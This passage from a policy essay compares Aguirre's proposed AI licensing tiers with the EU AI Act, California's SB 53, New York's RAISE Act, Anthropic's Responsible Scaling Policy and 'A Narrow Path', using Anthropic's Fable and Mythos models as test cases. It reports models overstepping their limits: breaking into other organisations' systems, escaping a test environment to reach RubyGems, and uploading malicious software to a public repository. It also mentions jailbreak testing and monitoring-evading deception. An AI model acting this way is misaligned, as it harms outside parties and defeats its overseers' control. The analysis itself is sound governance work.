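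Anthropic's own confidence in its models' safety has fallen. In April 2026 it concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase alignment risk, a conclusion that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, discusses. By September, Anthropic was acknowledging that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment as severe as that in the incidents. When it released Fable 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It kept that rating for Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the rating, though he calls such ratings ultimately "a function of vibes". The rating may well be right, but under Aguirre's definition it is not a guarantee unless someone can state it as a number and defend that number.

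The other specifications give a mixed picture:

- **Cybersecurity.** This depends mostly on the company's defences against theft of the model, which an authority would have to inspect.
- **Kill switch.** Anthropic can cut off its customers. Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. But a stolen copy would keep working, so this is not yet a switch that nobody can remove. The chip permission system in Aguirre's compute rules could supply one.
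- **Alignment with human values.** The essay does not say whose values count or how to measure them, so it is unclear what would satisfy this requirement.
- **Robustness to malicious use.** VKTR reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across the board. Anthropic conceded that preventing them completely is probably impossible. Fable might therefore meet a numerical limit on misuse but not an absolute one. Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards, would need a separate case.

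The incidents also show why the plan approved before training matters, since all four took place during Anthropic's pre-release tests, before a release licence would have applied. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. An authority could require that isolation in the plan and send inspectors to check it.

### Banning AGI while licensing it

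Aguirre calls for a prohibition on AGI, yet RT-3 offers a licence for it. These positions seem compatible because the licensing standard amounts to a prohibition until somebody learns to control such a system. He allows in *Keep the Future Human* that people may later choose to build a "genuinely controllable" AGI, once they understand the science well and have discussed the matter globally.

This reply works reasonably well for release, and the case of Fable 5.2 supports it. It is weaker for training. The eighth chapter says that the riskiest systems would need quantitative guarantees of safety and controllability before development, but the table requires only an approved plan from an RT-3 developer at that stage. A company could therefore build an AGI lawfully, find that it could not make the safety case, and be left with the kind of expensive, tempting and stealable system that Aguirre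 warns about. The table also does not make clear whether a company may use the model internally without a release licence. That would be a serious omission, because Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely to come from use inside the company than from outside use.

The table does not require the global discussion either. One government can approve the training of an AGI below the compute caps, and it may be lenient if it fears falling behind a rival. The Future of Life Institute answers that an uncontrollable AGI would endanger the country that built it more than any adversary could. A government would be strict if it believed this, but might not be if it thought its own companies could keep control. Moving the demand for quantitative guarantees to before training, as the eighth chapter proposes, would bring the table closer to the ban Aguirre wants.

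### Small companies and overstretched regulators

Licensing can protect large companies from competition, because they can spread the cost of lawyers, auditors and safety research over more customers. According to EconoTimes, former Trump administration adviser David Sacks has warned that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP could raise costs. Aguirre's tiers exempt weak systems and place few requirements on many narrow ones, so the burden would fall mainly on small companies with RT-2 systems. A start-up with a general, expert-level model that only answers questions would need a safety case, independent audits and approval in every country it wanted to serve.

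Regulators would struggle too. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that its first scan had flagged. Few regulators could repeat that work without the company's help, though outside experts could do some of it. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, the AI testing organisation, investigate the incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. An audit under the essay's rules might be similar, but the company could not refuse it.

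*Keep the Future Human* defends these requirements by comparing AI with aviation and medicines, whose agencies Aguirre calls imperfect but vital to the success of those industries. He adds that good regulation changes the direction of innovation and not the amount, though he offers no evidence for this. The comparison shows that a licensed industry can thrive. It is weaker evidence that regulators could keep up with AI, where Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 within months.

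Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks and will accept severe side effects in a drug for a deadly disease, but Aguirre's table accounts only for risk. Caputo and colleagues would eventually weigh AI's benefits too, but they think nobody can yet measure them well enough for a reasonable comparison with the risks.

Some of the strain is avoidable. Aguirre wants international bodies to harmonise standards and perhaps review safety cases, so that developers don't have to argue the same case in dozens of countries. Caputo and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes supply information about likely attackers, which companies would struggle to collect themselves. These measures would give small developers some help, though large ones would still have an advantage.

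### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. If the safety case later proves wrong, the developer cannot recall the copies. Anthropic could not have complied with the June directive in the same way if thousands of people had copies of Fable 5 on their own machines.

Aguirre gives open-weight models no exemption in *Keep the Future Human*. Because he assumes that people will remove whatever guardrails they can, the safety case would have to describe the model without its filters and refusals. He also expects closed models to spread unless there is very high assurance that they will stay secure.

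In RT-3, these rules come close to a ban on publishing models for download. A downloaded model has no irremovable kill switch unless the chips provide one, and it is hard to see how it could be robust to malicious use when the user can retrain it. In RT-2, authorities must approve a model wherever people can use it. People can use a published model almost anywhere, so read literally, the rule means a single government could block its release worldwide. A workable law would need some other arrangement, such as approval by an international body.

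Restricting open-weight models would sacrifice considerable benefits. Outside researchers can examine these models without asking the developer, and small companies can build on them without training their own. Aguirre describes his compute limits as compatible with "decentralized" or "public" AI that counters the concentration of power, but his licensing rules would exclude the most capable models from it. For an AGI, that restriction follows from his premises, since a mistake would be irreversible. It is harder to justify for an RT-2 model that adds little to what people can already download. A regulator could reasonably judge such a model by the additional risk it creates.

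## How the scheme compares with the EU AI Act and other frontier AI rules

Claude Fable 5.2 already falls under several sets of rules. The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever the company is based. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the largest models. Anthropic also has its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in September 2026 it made voluntary commitments to the White House. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and colleagues, 2024) is only a proposal, like Aguirre's essay, but it is stricter.

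The table shows what the main regimes would mean for Fable 5.2.

| Rules | What triggers them | Due before training | Due before release | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Keep the Future Human* (proposal) | Strong autonomy, generality and intelligence (RT-3), or compute above the caps (RT-4) | Official approval of a safety and security plan; banned in RT-4 | A safety case that bounds the risk; banned in RT-4 | The developer's home authority before training, and each country's authority before release there |
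| EU AI Act | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold | Testing, risk reduction and security; under the Code of Practice, a report to the AI Office | The Commission, but only within the EU |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; the main duties also require yearly revenue above $500 million | Nothing for the individual model, though a large developer must have a published safety framework | A public report that summarises the risk assessment | Nobody under this law; the state can seek fines |
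| Responsible Scaling Policy | Specific dangerous capabilities | No outside approval | Anthropic's own assessment of the risks and safeguards | Anthropic |
| *A Narrow Path* (proposal) | Compute, general ability and a list of banned abilities | A licence | A safety justification, and a licence for major new uses | National regulators, under an international treaty |

None of the rules in force requires a licence before training. None requires official approval before release either. Only the two proposals do.

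Governments can still stop a model without a licensing system. The US directive that cut off access to Fable 5 in June 2026 relied on export controls, which limit what foreigners can obtain. Export controls are a crude substitute for licensing because they don't give developers a safety standard to meet in advance.

### The EU AI Act

The Act classifies AI systems by how people use them. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four risk levels, from banned uses down to uses with minimal or no risk. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs is high-risk, even if it is weak in all three of Aguirre's properties and would therefore fall in RT-0, which has no requirements.

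The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, based on capability. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Fable 5.2 almost certainly belongs in this class, as would an equally large model that only answers questions, though Aguirre would put that model a tier lower.

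The developer of such a model must test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The details are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. A company that signs this chapter writes a framework with its own risk tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable. It normally brings in independent evaluators and sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

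The report is similar to a safety case, but the company can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree with the report. According to an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and the EU should build the capacity to check those declarations, including claims about compute.

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In extreme cases the Commission can also withdraw or recall a model, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan,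 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

In a note to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre says he thinks the Act will reduce some risks, but that it has weak enforcement over US companies, exempts military AI, and does not prevent anyone from developing AGI.

His point about US companies is weaker than it was in March 2025, when the Commission could not yet enforce the rules on models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny,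 2026). Both companies replied. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January.

Still, the Commission has not yet fined either company over the incidents, and it depends heavily on what companies tell it. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software repository. The Commission could remove Fable 5.2 from the European market, but it could not stop Anthropic from using the model in California.

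Aguirre's other two criticisms still hold. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Commission's overview lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring, and developing AGI is not among them. An amendment in July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the bans to systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but not to AGI development.

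It is also unclear how far the Act covers development. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement, but the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", which makes it hard to apply to unreleased models. The exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, though the Act's definition of these seems to cover only planned trials, not a model that reaches the internet by mistake.

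Stanciuc reports that the Commission might get around the problem by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, the EU's rules will have little force until a model is close to release. Aguirre's RT-3 rules avoid this difficulty because they apply explicitly to training.

The 2026 amendment mostly delayed the rules on high-risk uses. The rules for listed uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay only gave the EU more time. An employer that uses Fable 5.2 to screen applicants therefore has longer to prepare, but Anthropic's duties did not change. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent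 guide to the amendment, notes that it did not roll back any rules already in force.

### California and New York

SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report with a summary of its risk assessment. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, which Aguirre's table does not clearly cover. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of Anthropic's size.

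The law is more precise than the essay about what counts as a catastrophe. The harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A regulator could use this definition for "major harm," which Aguirre leaves undefined.

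SB 53's rules on reporting incidents are narrower. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception counts only if the model deceives its developer to undermine monitoring or other controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, Anthropic found no injuries and no attempt at concealment, so it probably did not have to report the incident.

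The compute threshold may also leave out important models. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less. The law counts the original training run and later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning, but does not mention the compute used to train a larger model that supplied training data. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and 5 × 10^25 to train a smaller one on its outputs. The smaller model is below California's threshold, but Aguirre's accounting would add the two figures and count it as 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

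Since June 2026, Anthropic has advised lowering the threshold for such rules to 10^25 FLOP, the figure the EU already uses. That would cover many more of today's important models, but at the rate of improvement Aguirre quotes, better algorithms would offset the tenfold cut in about two and a half years. California's technology department must recommend updates to the state law's definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

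California's revenue test would limit the extra costs that David Sacks warns of, because it exempts developers with yearly revenue below $500 million from the heaviest duties. Those developers would still have to publish basic information about their models and report incidents.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

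### Company frameworks and outside auditors

SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both require companies to have a framework, but largely let each company decide which capabilities are dangerous and what to do about them. The content of frameworks like the Responsible Scaling Policy therefore matters a great deal.

Anthropic's policy originally defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. When the Future of Life Institute cited them in its February 2025 table, a model moved up a level if it reached a capability threshold. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. Once a model reached a threshold, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards before releasing the model, and had to pause training if it could not secure the model adequately.

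Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The third version still ties safeguards to particular dangers, including weapons, sabotage by the model and automated research. But it separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it drops the firm promise to stop whenever safeguards fall short. Anthropic instead promised regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

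The Future of Life Institute had predicted this kind of retreat when it published its table, arguing that voluntary commitments were not enough because competition gives companies a reason to abandon them. Anthropic can reasonably reply that pausing alone would only let less careful developers take the lead, but this defence also supports Aguirre's case for rules that bind every company.

Thresholds based on specific dangers have an advantage over Aguirre's three properties because developers can tell from them what to protect against. Such thresholds can explain why Fable 5.2 has stricter safeguards than Mythos 5.2, whereas counting Aguirre's properties puts both in the same tier.

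A threshold for biological weapons would catch the narrow virology system that Aguirre admits his table places in too low a tier, provided that the developer had adopted one. The EU's rules on systemic risk and SB 53 would probably both miss such a system because they cover only general models.

Specific thresholds miss dangers that nobody has thought of. A model that is autonomous, general and expert could cause harm in a way that no framework lists, and it would still fall in RT-3 under Aguirre's table. A regulator could combine the two approaches, using the three properties to decide how much scrutiny a model gets and the specific capabilities to decide what its safety case must cover.

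Differences between companies' practices are another problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which organised the expert meeting behind Caputo and colleagues' memo, notes that these differences have encouraged experimentation but make it hard to compare developers or see the overall risk. It recommends more standardised tiers that leave some room to innovate. Aguirre's tiers would supply a common scale, though national authorities could still disagree about how much risk to accept at each level.

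In the United States, outside auditors may soon provide some of the checking that company frameworks lack. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to apply.

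These audits could still be useful, particularly if the auditors get access to unreleased models and can publish what they find. They would be much weaker than the audits in Aguirre's scheme, where an authority could refuse a licence because of a bad result. Under the accord, a company hires its own auditor, and no law requires it to withhold a model that the auditor considers unsafe.

### A Narrow Path

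In *A Narrow Path*, Miotti and colleagues aim to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. They would ban its development, along with AI systems that can break out of the environment meant to contain them and systems that improve other AI systems. Developers would need a licence for any training run above a set amount of compute and another for major new uses of a model. Operators of large data centres would also need a licence.

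Fable 5.2 would probably be illegal under this plan. Earlier Claude models have broken into outside systems, and Anthropic uses its models in its own AI research. Aguirre's RT-3 would at least let Anthropic try to show that the model was controllable.

The plan would also create international institutions to enforce the limits and run a joint research laboratory. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes the plan as sending all frontier development through a single international entity and using categorical bans instead of graduated restrictions. He endorses it but expects it to need even more political will and coordination than his own proposal.

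The pressure to race is a serious weakness of leaving approval to national authorities. Having a single developer would remove much of that pressure, but it would also concentrate a great deal of power in one institution, and any mistake in its design or leadership would affect everyone. Bans on specific abilities are also difficult in practice, because a developer may not know whether a model can break out until after training and testing it.

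Aguirre is probably right that his plan would be easier to start than the joint laboratory proposed in *A Narrow Path*. One country could pass his liability rules and license its own developers without a treaty, while the laboratory would need the leading AI powers to agree first. The difference is smaller for superintelligence, because Aguirre's compute caps also depend on an international agreement.
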